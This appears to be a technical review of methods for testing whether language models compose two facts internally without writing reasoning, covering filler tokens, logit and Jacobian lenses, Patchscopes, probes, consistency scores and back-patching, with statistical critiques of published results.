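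Many recent models are further trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A company that offers such a model online may return only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. The researcher then sees "Lula" and can't tell from the text whether the model wrote "Stevie Wonder" first. This could change the result substantially. In tests by Khandelwal and Pavlick, the compositionality gap was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that could use up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning. They caution that o4-mini is proprietary and that both models can also use external tools, so it is hard to say exactly what caused the improvement.

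Users can turn reasoning off in some models. Greenblatt notes in Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon*, which describes tests on mathematics problems, that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro lack this option, which makes them tricky to test. His two-hop tests still include Gemini 3 Pro. If an interface reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, a researcher can discard every reply that used any, but must trust the company's count. As with other unusable replies, discarding these may remove the harder questions.

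Researchers have more control over models with public weights. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi K2.5. They started its reply for it with the markers that open and close its reasoning, leaving nothing between them, so that the model continued as if it had finished thinking. This rules out a hidden chain of thought because the researchers run the model themselves and can see every token. It may also put the model in an unusual situation. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether training a model to reason in writing changes what it does internally when it is allowed to write.

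### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A researcher can forbid written reasoning and still give the model more text to process before it answers. One method is to place filler tokens, which have no useful content, between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. Another is to repeat the question several times, which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman also count as filler in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They report that neither Claude 2 nor GPT-3.5 did better with filler than when answering directly, but some newer models do. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 from 61% to 70% on questions about the letters of a name that the model must first recall, such as how the name of the capital of Haryana, India, ends.

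Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute but no additional layers. Write h(l, t) for the hidden state of token t after layer l. In a transformer,

h(l + 1, t) depends only on h(l, 1), h(l, 2), …, h(l, t).

Information can move to later tokens, but each computation moves it up one layer and never back down. In a model with 80 layers, any chain of computations from the question to the answer can therefore use at most 80 layers, whether there are no dots or 300. The model can return a result to the first layer by writing out the bridge entity, which becomes new input, but not through dots that the researcher supplies.

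The additional positions can still help, because the model can look up several facts in parallel or try the same lookup at more than one position. Repeating the question also removes the word-order problem in the running example. The token for "mother" in the second copy can draw on everything the model computed at the end of the first, if enough layers remain. Filler before the question should help much less, because attention only reaches backwards and those positions can't contain any information about the question. Brauer and colleagues found no improvement when they put the filler first.

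This also counts against the simpler explanation that strange-looking filler just makes the model more careful by signaling a difficult test. Brauer and colleagues ran a more direct experiment with questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They used 500 pairs of questions, each pair adding the same number to different facts. At the filler positions only, they replaced the stored information that later tokens read through attention with the information from the other question. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, so the dots evidently held information that the model used. However, the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases.

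Brauer and colleagues also compared filler dots with a written chain of thought, using chains of small equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. They describe this as a visual comparison on one task and do not claim it shows that the two processes are different algorithms.

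A correct answer after dots or repeats supplied by the researcher still counts as latent under the definition used here, because nobody has written out the bridge entity. But answering after this filler is a different test from answering immediately, so the researcher should report the two rates separately. The one-hop and shortened questions need the same filler as the two-hop question. Otherwise the model might appear to lack a fact that it could have recalled with filler. Trying many filler lengths and reporting only the best result exaggerates the benefit, so researchers should choose the length using a separate set of questions.

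Because the model answers the same questions under both conditions, the comparison should use the individual changes. Suppose that repeating the question raises the number of correct answers in the earlier example from 35 to 50 out of 375. If these were two unrelated sets of questions, the difference would be compatible with chance (p ≈ 0.08). But suppose 30 answers changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. McNemar's test looks only at these 45 changes:

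(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 5, so p ≈ 0.03.

Brauer and colleagues used this test on questions whose answer is the sum of two facts, such as two atomic numbers. Filler improved DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy only slightly, but counting changed 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, and the test gave p ≈ 0.0005.

The process is harder to call latent when the model writes the filler itself, because the filler could then contain the bridge. For example, the model could count to 37 and stop there because rubidium is element 37, which it couldn't do with a fixed row of 25 dots. After seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 produced its own filler in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts it solved more equations than without filler.

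## Checking whether the bridge entity is represented inside the model

When a model answers "Lula" immediately, its reply doesn't mention Stevie Wonder. If the model identified him before answering, at least one hidden state between the title and the answer should contain information about him. The numbers in a hidden state have no labels, so researchers need a readout, a procedure that converts them into words or into a score for a particular entity. Every readout adds some computation, so a researcher who finds Stevie Wonder this way still has to work out whether the model or the readout identified him.

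### The entity recall score

The simplest readout reuses the model's own last step, the conversion of a hidden state into token probabilities. This also works on hidden states from earlier layers, because they all contain equally many numbers. Researchers call this the logit lens, after the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. In the "Superstition" study, Yang and colleagues apply it at the last token of the descriptive mention and look up the first token of the bridge entity's name:

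EntRec(l) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x(l)) W_U), read at the first token of e2.

Here x(l) is the hidden state after layer l. LayerNorm rescales it, as the model does before computing its final output. The matrix W_U then converts the result into a raw score for each token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If "Stevie" gets a probability of 1%, the entity recall score is log 0.01, or about −4.6.

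At the last layer, this is the log probability that the model would write "Stevie" straight after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". At an earlier layer, it is the log probability the model would assign to "Stevie" if the remaining layers were skipped. No single value counts as recall, since a rare name might score low even in a model that can correctly name the singer. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the score for the real description with the score for a changed one.

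Researchers change either the song or the relation in the description. In entity substitution, "the singer of 'Superstition'" becomes "the singer of 'Thriller'". In relation substitution, it might become "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" or "a critic of 'Superstition'". They then count how often the bridge entity scores higher with the original description than with the substitute.

They ran this test on TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts that they built from Wikidata, each with a matching one-hop prompt. It covers 52 types of composition, such as the mother of a song's singer or the stock exchange of a video game's developer. Each type has between 31 and 3,761 prompts. In about half of the prompts, the bridge is either the author of a novel or the developer of a video game.

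The researchers chose entities with many references in Wikidata, but they kept prompts even when a model failed to recall the facts. They also kept prompts with shortcuts, such as one where the founder of the organization led by Vasily Levanov is Levanov himself. This kind of shortcut matters little here because the score concerns only the bridge. A head entity that reveals the bridge is a bigger problem, as in "the country with Warsaw as its capital".

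In Llama 2 7B, the bridge entity scored higher with the real head entity than with the substitute in at most 71% of prompts, depending on the layer. It scored higher with the real relation than with a substitute in at most 63%. Chance would give 50%.

These figures measure how often the score rose, so the model did not necessarily recall the bridge in 71% of cases. A rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from 1% to 90%. Some of the increases could also be due to chance. If the real head always raised the score in 42% of prompts and made no systematic difference in the other 58%, the score would still rise by chance in half of that 58%, for a total of 42 + 29 = 71%. The same calculation for relations gives a real effect in only 26% of prompts.

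The results varied widely between types. At the best layer for each type, 18 of the 52 types exceeded 80% with entity substitution and 21 did with relation substitution. For prompts about the president of a country identified by its national anthem, the figures were 97% and 87%.

The layer also affects how to interpret these percentages. Yang and colleagues number the model's 32 layers from 0, so the 71% peak, in layer 31, comes from the last one. The hidden state there can't influence the answer, because no layer remains in which a later token could read it. The lower relation peak of 63% occurs in layer 20, where the model could still use the bridge.

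### Association, first tokens and the comma test

Each substitution controls for something that the other leaves open. If only the song changes, the score for "Stevie" could rise because the title often appears near his name, whatever the relation. Changing the relation and keeping the title addresses this, but then the score could rise because the word "singer" makes every singer's name more likely. Even passing both tests does not show that the model combined the title with the relation. Consider these invented scores for "Stevie":

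| | "the singer of" | "a plagiarist of" |
|---|---|---|
| 'Superstition' | −6 | −8 |
| 'Thriller' | −9 | −11 |

The real description beats both substitutes. But 'Superstition' adds 3 with either relation and "the singer of" adds 2 with either title, so two separate associations explain everything. A rough check is to compare the differences:

[−6 − (−8)] − [−9 − (−11)] = 2 − 2 = 0.

If the model identifies the singer, the top-left score should be higher than the sum of the two associations predicts, making the result positive. A positive result would still not be conclusive, because some substitutes change more than the relation. For example, a name is a natural continuation after "the singer of 'Superstition'" but not after "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Other substitutes are negations, such as the university where a person was not accepted. A model that handles negation badly might still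 recall the person's real university, which would make its recall look weaker than it is.

The score also measures only the first token of the name. "Stevie" could also begin "Stevie Nicks", and "United" begins the names of several countries. In models that split numbers into single digits, the first token of 1984 is "1", which is also the first token of every other year in the twentieth century. The substitution test partly corrects for this, because a token that scores well regardless of the description will score well in both versions. It doesn't correct for cases where both versions describe entities whose names start with the same token, or where the real description leads the model to represent the wrong Stevie.

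Yang and colleagues tested whether the score measures recall by using the fact that a name can follow a description and a comma, as in "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". If the score measures recall, artificially raising it should make the model more likely to write the name after the comma. Raising it usually had this effect in most of the middle and later layers of the same Llama 2 model. The hidden state at the description therefore affects whether the name appears two tokens later, which counts against the idea that the score reflects only the very next word. But the test still uses only the first token of the name, and a model could raise the probability of "Stevie" without recalling anything else about him.

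### Letting the model name the bridge

A readout can avoid the first-token problem by making the model write the whole name. Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues published in 2024, does this by moving a hidden state from one prompt to another. Biran and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Run the model on the two-hop question and save the hidden state at the last token of 'Superstition' after one layer.
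2. Give the same model an unrelated prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and then ends with "x".
3. At one layer, overwrite the hidden state of "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing and check whether it names Stevie Wonder.

The list encourages the model to name whatever the inserted vector represents and then describe it. Biran and colleagues prefer this to training a separate classifier on the hidden states. They argue that if the model itself can extract the name from the vector, it can probably extract the same information when it answers the two-hop question.

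They tried every combination of source and destination layer, generating three continuations for each. A source layer counted as a success if any continuation named the bridge entity. They ran this test on six models, separating questions the model answered correctly from questions where it knew both facts but answered incorrectly. They also searched for the answer entity at the last token of the whole question. In the table, "7B" means 7 billion weights.

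| Model (number of layers) | Bridge found: right answers | Bridge found: wrong answers | Mean first layer for the bridge: right / wrong | Answer entity found at the last token: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 73% / 47% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 71% / 33% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 74% / 40% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 86% / 50% |
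| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 80% / 65% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 77% / 52% |

In every model, Biran and colleagues could extract the bridge at the description in earlier layers, on average, than they could extract the answer at the last token. For correctly answered questions in the larger Llama 3 model, the mean first layer was 27.1 for the bridge and 30.7 for the answer. This order is expected if the model identifies John Lennon first and Yoko Ono second. The researchers also report that the bridge generally appears later when the model answers wrongly, which holds for four of the six models. They then used back-patching, an intervention that gives the model another chance to process a hidden state.

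The bridge can also be extracted at the last token in 34% to 75% of correctly answered questions. In three of the four Llama models, however, it first appears there in a later layer, on average, than the answer does. If the model copied the bridge to the last token and then looked up the answer, the bridge should appear first, though the two averages come from different sets of questions. The model may carry out the second step with information that isn't yet recognizable as the bridge at that position.

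### When the second prompt does the work

The last column of the table is a reason for caution, because Patchscopes still found the correct answer for 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. The model may have represented the correct answer, but another answer outweighed it. Or the hidden state may have contained only the information needed to work out the answer, and the model finished the computation after the state was copied. Copying a vector from layer 25 to layer 5 of a 32-layer model, for example, lets about 27 more layers process it.

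The same could happen with the bridge entity. If the hidden state at 'Superstition' contains only the title and the fact that the question concerns a singer, the model may look up Stevie Wonder while it processes the second prompt, and the researcher will mistakenly attribute the lookup to the first. Copying from an early layer to the same layer doesn't prevent this, because most of the layers have yet to process the copied state.

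Biran and colleagues' comparison of layers in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model fits either interpretation. In early layers, Patchscopes could extract bridges that were not among the top tokens when the researchers projected the hidden state directly onto the vocabulary. They see this as an advantage of Patchscopes, which they think detects the entity in a form that the projection misses. But the same pattern would appear if the hidden state contained only the ingredients for the bridge. Hidden states from late layers yielded the bridge almost only when the researchers inserted them after the final layer, where the second prompt can add almost nothing.

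The early layers in the table are therefore best understood as the point from which the model can reach the bridge entity. The table does not show that the model has already identified Stevie Wonder by layer 9. The result is still useful, because the model also has the later layers available when it answers the original question.

Changing the relation would help here as well. If the hidden state from "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" also makes the model write "Stevie Wonder", the vector probably represents the song, and the model recalls the singer while processing the second prompt. The position of the name matters too. A continuation that starts "Stevie Wonder is" suggests that the vector represents him, while "Superstition is a song by Stevie Wonder" suggests that it represents the song.

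Searching so many combinations also makes accidental successes more likely. A 32-layer model has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of layers, so three continuations for each pair give 3,072 attempts per question. Suppose that an irrelevant hidden state had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the name on each attempt. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.9999^3,072 ≈ 26%.

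For a model with 80 layers and 19,200 attempts, the chance of at least one accidental match would be about 85% if each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The real attempts are far from independent, and the chance of accidentally naming an obscure novelist is much smaller than this invented figure, but the figure is not absurd for a country like the United States. The most direct baseline is to run the same search on the hidden state from a 'Thriller' question and count how often it produces "Stevie Wonder".

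Biran and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because a decoding method can miss an entity that the model represents. The figures are lower bounds only if accidental successes are rare. The extraction rate also may not be a reliable measure of ability. The Pythia models have the highest rates for the bridge entity, but Biran and colleagues could collect only 173 and 172 questions that these models answered correctly, compared with 379 to 656 for the Llama 3 models.

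### Countries and years in Mistral 7B

In the SOCRATES study, Yang and colleagues used Patchscopes to compare two types of bridge. They took questions whose two facts Mistral 7B knew and copied hidden states from the end of descriptions such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into a second prompt. They replaced Syria, an example in that prompt, with the video game StarCraft because naming a country there could make the model more likely to name countries.

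The model produced the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Models also answer questions with a country as the bridge far better, as one would expect if a clear representation of the bridge helps a model combine the facts. The researchers had too few usable questions to test cities and universities in the same way.

Countries and years differ in other ways that weaken the comparison. The researchers counted a success if the bridge appeared anywhere in the continuation. Most of the country questions start from a university, and a short description of a university often includes its country, while a short description of a person may include a nationality or profession but not a birth year. If the hidden state represents only the head entity, the model could therefore name the correct country by accident more often than the correct year. The two remaining examples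 in the second prompt also describe DiCaprio as American and Samsung as South Korean, which may encourage descriptions that mention places.

Comparing questions within one type would avoid this. For example, a researcher could check whether birth years are easier to extract when the model answers correctly. Biran and colleagues already compare correct and incorrect answers for their own mixture of bridges, and the difference varies by model. The extraction rate was 15 percentage points higher for correct answers in the smaller Llama 2 model, well outside sampling error, but there was almost no difference in the larger Llama 2 model and none in the smaller Llama 3 model.

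In their survey, Pan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the Mistral experiment, that models answer shortcut-prone questions without internally constructing the bridge entity at all. But the experiment compared countries with years in a test set from which the researchers had already removed likely shortcuts, so it did not compare questions with shortcuts to questions without them.

### Correcting for the layer

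The logit lens decodes every layer as if it represented information the same way as the final layer. A direction that represents "Stevie" after layer 31 may represent something else after layer 10, in which case the entity recall score will be low even if the entity is represented there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, corrects for this using a method called the Jacobian lens.

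A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, it records how much each number in a final hidden state changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier one. The researchers calculated these tables on 1,000 prompts that resembled pretraining text and averaged them:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t
lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h)).

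Multiplying an intermediate hidden state by J(l) converts it into the representation used by the last layer, which is then converted into token probabilities in the usual way. Without J(l), the formula becomes the logit lens. The average includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one, so a word can score highly because the hidden state would make the model output it later. The result therefore depends less on what the model is about to write.

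One of the test prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, but it was among the top words in the intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 immediately produced the correct answer, 49. The lens ranked 21 highest at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

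These examples show that a current model can represent an intermediate result that it does not write. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers confirmed that the intermediate was visible before using a prompt to test whether the model relied on it. The basic lens also works only for single tokens such as "spider", which usually rules out full names such as "Stevie Wonder", although the paper describes extensions to longer words and phrases. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers were too noisy to interpret.

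The study also compares its method with the tuned lens, which trains a translation for each layer so that the result matches the model's eventual output. On prompts with an unwritten intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer, because its training rewards predicting the output. A researcher who used it on the running example might find "Lula" in the middle layers and wrongly conclude that the model never represented Stevie Wonder. The study found the simpler logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for this purpose, and in the last several layers the logit lens agreed closely with the study's own method.

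### Probes trained on examples

A probe is a small model or a fixed direction that researchers fit to hidden states whose content they already know. A common version is a linear classifier:

P(bridge is k | h) = softmax(W h + b) for entity k,

where training sets the values of W and b. The classifier does not depend on the tokens in a name, so it can find a bridge that the vocabulary-based methods miss. But it can also learn the first hop by itself. If the training examples include "the singer of 'Superstition'", the probe may learn that a hidden state containing that title should get the label "Stevie Wonder", even if the model never made the connection.

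To prevent this, a researcher can train the probe on some of Stevie Wonder's songs and test it on others. The songs still share features such as period and style, so a better test also uses other kinds of descriptions. This is easier for countries and years, which have many possible heads, than for a novelist with only one famous book.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds its probes from averages:

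probe for k = mean h over prompts that imply k − mean h over all the intermediates.

The prompts for each bridge entity refer to it through different clues and ask different questions about it. For China, one prompt might identify the country by a landmark and ask for its capital, while another might identify it by its leader and ask for its currency. Averaging across the prompts removes much of what is specific to each one, including its answer. The probe may still pick up a general topic, such as East Asia, as well as the country itself.

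The researchers then tried to rebuild each probe from 25 of the Jacobian lens's word directions. These typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, so most of the pattern that distinguishes one unwritten intermediate from another lies outside the part that the lens can translate into words. Some of it may be detailed knowledge about the entity, and some may come from similarities between the prompts. The part that accounts for more of the variance is not necessarily more important, so the researchers next changed the two parts separately.

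Researchers can also check for the bridge entity without looking for its name, by comparing hidden states from prompts that share it. "The singer of 'Superstition'" and "the singer of 'Sir Duke'" both refer to Stevie Wonder, so if a model identifies the singer, its hidden states for the two phrases should become more alike. A common measure is cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pan and colleagues' survey reports that Ye and colleagues (2025) used a cosine-based method and found that hidden states for the same intermediate entity clustered in the middle layers when models began to generalize to new combinations of facts.

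Here too, two songs by one singer may be similar for other reasons, so a researcher should compare them with songs of the same period and style by other singers. The researcher should also change the relation, for example from "the singer of" to "critics of". If the hidden states for critics of 'Superstition' and critics of 'Sir Duke' are as similar as those for the singers, the similarity probably comes from the songs.

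Readouts based on features need the same check. Lindsey and colleagues' Texas features, for example, came from a separate network trained to break a model's internal activity into recurring parts. Because Dallas is strongly associated with Texas, a Texas feature could become active at the city's name even in a sentence unrelated to states or capitals. The feature would still represent the bridge, but its activity would not show that the model had carried out the first hop.

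### A bridge that the readout misses

A negative result is even harder to interpret. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clear example of a model using information that the lens does not detect. The researchers gave Claude passages with lines of similar length to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length in some form, but number words almost never appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout while the model processed the same passage.

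Line length isn't a bridge entity, but a similar problem could arise when the bridge entity is a year. In another experiment, the hidden states for prompts about number words only weakly matched the directions for those words. The researchers suggest that the model may represent small numbers in a form that does not line up with the tokens. If this also applies to years, part of the difference in results between countries and years could come from the readout, and a failed extraction wouldn't show that the model did not know which year the question meant.

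Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both depend on the vocabulary, so a probe that detects the bridge entity where they fail would be better evidence than agreement between the two lenses. A researcher can also test a method on the one-hop prompt "The singer of 'Superstition' is", reading the middle layers just before the model correctly answers "Stevie Wonder". If the method does not detect him there either, its failure on the two-hop question is little evidence that the model did not represent him.

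A model can represent the bridge entity strongly and still answer incorrectly. According to Pan and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced some two-hop errors to upper layers that gave the bridge entity so much weight that it outweighed the correct answer. In the running example, such a model would represent the singer very clearly and might answer "Stevie Wonder" when the question asks for his mother.

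## Checking whether the model uses the bridge entity

A model can represent Stevie Wonder at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and still answer "Lula" without using that representation. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the representation while the model processes the question and see whether this affects the answer. Researchers have tried strengthening the representation of the bridge entity, erasing it, moving it to an earlier layer and replacing it with that of another entity.

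### The consistency score

Yang and colleagues strengthened the bridge entity. They compared the model's next-token probabilities after the two-hop prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with those after the one-hop prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model goes through the bridge, strengthening Stevie Wonder should make the first set of probabilities more like the second, even if the model has the wrong name for his mother. The measure of similarity is the consistency score:

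H(Q, P) = −Σ_i P_i log Q_i
consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2).

Here p2 is the probability distribution over the next token after the two-hop prompt, and p1 is the distribution after the one-hop prompt. H is the cross-entropy, which is low when Q gives a high probability to the tokens that are likely under P. Averaging both directions makes the score the same whichever prompt comes first. A score closer to zero means greater consistency.

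Yang and colleagues preferred cross-entropy to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence because the divergence includes an entropy term that can dominate the comparison. But cross-entropy depends on how spread out the probabilities are, so the score isn't highest when the two prompts' probabilities are identical. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the one-hop prompt gives them 60% and 40%. If the two-hop prompt also gives 60% and 40%, the score is −0.673. If it gives 70% and 30%, the score is slightly higher, −0.664. The score can therefore rise because the model became more confident in the leading one-hop answer, even when the two sets of probabilities haven't moved closer together.

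As a check, the researchers added hints to the two-hop prompt. The score was much higher when the prompt first stated that the singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. It was lower than with that hint alone when the prompt also gave his mother's name, which the model could copy. Both changes would be expected if the score reflects recall of what the model knows about him.

To strengthen the bridge, they used the entity recall score, the log probability of the first token of its name. Call this R(x) and the consistency score C(x), where x is the hidden state at the end of the description in some layer. They moved x slightly in the direction that raises R fastest and calculated how C changes:

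x(α) = x + α ∇R(x)
dC/dα at α = 0 is ∇C(x) · ∇R(x).

The second line follows from the chain rule. The result is positive if the direction that strengthens "Stevie" makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction that raises consistency. As in the recall test, the researchers counted how often the result was positive and ignored its size. In a model with random weights, it was positive about half the time.

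For Llama 2 7B, the sign was positive in at most 64% of prompts, and this peak did not rise with model size. As with the recall scores, chance successes inflate the figure. A reliable effect in only 28% of prompts would produce it if the sign were positive by chance in half of the rest. The peak is in layer 30, counting from 0, so the changed hidden state can affect the answer only through layer 31. In that layer, the model would have to move information about Stevie Wonder from the description to the last token and also recall his mother. That seems a lot for one layer, although the sign was also positive more than half the time in the middle layers.

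Some question types did much better, with 10 of the 52 exceeding 80% at the best layer. These included questions about the founder of the university where a person studied (86%) and the president of the country with a given anthem (84%), though the anthem type has only 38 prompts.

The random model provides a baseline for a network with no learned knowledge, but not for a trained model in which a researcher strengthens the wrong entity. Pushing the hidden state towards "Stevie" could make the model more likely to output any personal name, which would bring it closer to the one-hop output without involving his mother. A better control would push towards "Michael" and count how often the output still moves closer to the one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". On the other hand, the test changes a single token in a single layer. Yang and colleagues point out that the real process is probably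 spread across several, so the 64% may understate how often the model uses the bridge.

### Both hops in the same prompt

Yang and colleagues then counted the prompts that passed both tests in the same layer, meaning that the real description raised recall of the bridge and strengthening the bridge raised consistency. In Llama 2 7B, at most 46% of prompts passed both when the comparison description named a different song, and at most 38% when it used a different relation. They compare these figures with a chance level of 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

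That is the right baseline for a model that performs neither hop. But a model that recalls the bridge and never uses it would also beat 25%. With the peak of 71% for the first hop, it would score

0.71 × 0.50 = 0.355.

Yang and colleagues make the same calculation for the last layer, where a change at the description can no longer affect the answer. If both hops occur at their peak rates but have nothing to do with each other, the expected figure is

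0.71 × 0.64 = 0.454,

which is almost exactly the 46% they observed. For the changed relation, the same calculation gives 0.63 × 0.64 = 0.40, slightly more than the observed 38%. The joint figures therefore add almost nothing to the two separate ones, and they hardly show that the hops are linked.

This check is approximate because the peaks lie in different layers: 31 and 20 for the first hop and 30 for the second. The product of two peaks is the most that independence would allow in any one layer, so the real figure for independence is probably lower, and there may be some link after all. The proper comparison is within each layer l:

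excess(l) = P(both, l) − P(first hop, l) × P(second hop, l).

The joint pass rate should also be compared with the product of the separate pass rates within each type of question. Suppose half the prompts pass each test 90% of the time and the other half pass each 50% of the time, with no link between the tests in either half. The joint rate is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 53%, but the product of the average rates is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The four-point excess would come entirely from mixing easy and hard types.

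Even a true excess of zero wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use the bridge entity. The second test artificially strengthens the bridge entity, so a prompt can pass that test even if its description didn't evoke Stevie Wonder on its own.

### Erasing the bridge

If the model needs the bridge entity, removing it should make the right answer less likely. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, tried this with Llama 2 7B and OpenAlpaca, a model with 3 billion weights. They worked at the last token of the question, where the model produces its answer. For one layer at a time, they used the logit lens to convert the hidden state into token scores, lowered the scores of the bridge entity's tokens to the minimum, and converted the result back:

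h* = h + (v* − v) W_Uᵀ (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹.

Here v and v* are the scores before and after the change, W_U is the matrix that turns hidden states into scores, and h* is the new hidden state. The remaining layers then ran as usual. In both models, erasing the bridge in roughly layers 15 to 20 made the correct answer less likely. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect in any layer.

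This is better evidence that the model uses the bridge entity than the gradient test, since it measures the effect on the answer itself and includes a control. But random tokens are a weak control. A hidden state contains far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so lowering the score for "France" generally changes other scores too. The scores for related words will also fall, and if the question asks for France's capital, "Paris" may be one of them. Erasing "Germany" instead would show how much of the drop comes from this overlap.

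Li and colleagues also tried to repair a model's wrong answers to two-hop questions when it knew both facts. They copied the output of one attention or multi-layer perceptron module from the one-hop question into the two-hop one. Copying attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 raised the probability of the right answer most. These layers fall within the range where erasing the bridge did damage. However, by the end of a one-hop question such as "The head of state of France is", the model may already have recalled Emmanuel Macron. The copied output could then contain the answer, and the repair would not be evidence about whether the model uses the bridge.

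A follow-up experiment helps to separate these possibilities. The researchers permanently edited the weights of one attention module so that its output for a two-hop question would match its output for the one-hop question, and tested the edited model on other questions. One edit used a question about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, the French detective invented by Edgar Allan Poe. Before the edit, Llama 2 answered "France". Afterwards it answered "United States of America", and its answer to where Dupin's creator died changed from Paris to Baltimore. The answer to the nationality question doesn't contain Baltimore, so in this case the edit seems to have made Poe himself available to the model.

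On average, the edits raised the probability of the right answer by 1,700% on the edited questions but by 127% on questions that shared only the first hop. Much of the benefit may therefore have been specific to one answer.

Li and colleagues compared their edits with memory injection, a method by Sakarvadia and colleagues that adds the bridge entity directly to the hidden state. On Llama 2, the injection raised the probability of the right answer by 221% on average. It also raised the probability of the same answer to unrelated questions by 2,672%, though from a very low starting point. The injection may simply have made the answer more likely whatever the question, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the model used the bridge entity.

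### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues suggest why a model might represent the bridge and still fail to use it. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact that the model can look up in layer 10 may be unavailable in layer 25. In their account, the lower layers identify the singer at the last token of the song title, the middle layers pass information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers look up his mother. If the model identifies Stevie Wonder only above the layers that store the fact about his mother, it has "hopped too late" to look her up.

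They tested this by giving the model a second chance, a procedure they call back-patching:

1. Run the question and save the hidden state at one token after a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again and overwrite the hidden state at the same token with the saved one, but at an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
3. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

The saved state passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. The researcher doesn't need to know the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues applied the procedure to questions the models had answered wrongly even though they could recall both facts.

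| Model | Wrong answers tested | Repaired at the end of the description | Repaired at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

A question counts as repaired in these rates if any pair of layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so accidental successes could inflate the rates, as in the Patchscopes search. Measuring any inflation requires a control, such as choosing a single pair of layers on half the questions and testing it on the other half, or inserting hidden states from unrelated questions and counting the accidental repairs.

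Biran and colleagues also report that 100% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Under the same lenient rule, an answer counts as staying correct if back-patching between at least one pair of layers leaves it correct, so this result doesn't show that back-patching is generally safe.

The layers where repairs succeeded only partly fit the account. In Llama 2 13B, repairs at the last token mostly moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one, as expected if the second fact is available only in the lower layers. Repairs at the end of the description mostly started from the lower layers. Biran and colleagues suggest that these gave the model a better chance to complete the first hop, which would address a different failure. Alternatively, the extra layers may only have strengthened an answer that the model had already found, since Patchscopes often found the right answer at the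 last token even when the model answered wrongly.

Biran and colleagues tested when information passes from the title to the last token by blocking the last token from attending to the title across seven consecutive layers and checking whether the output changed. Together with two readout methods, this test detected the transfer in 71% to 97% of cases. In five of the six models, the transfer first occurred earlier when the answer was wrong. In Llama 3 70B, for example, it first occurred at layer 20 on average for wrong answers and layer 29 for right ones. For wrong answers, the bridge first became readable at the title around layer 29, so the last token may have received information from the title before the model had identified the bridge.

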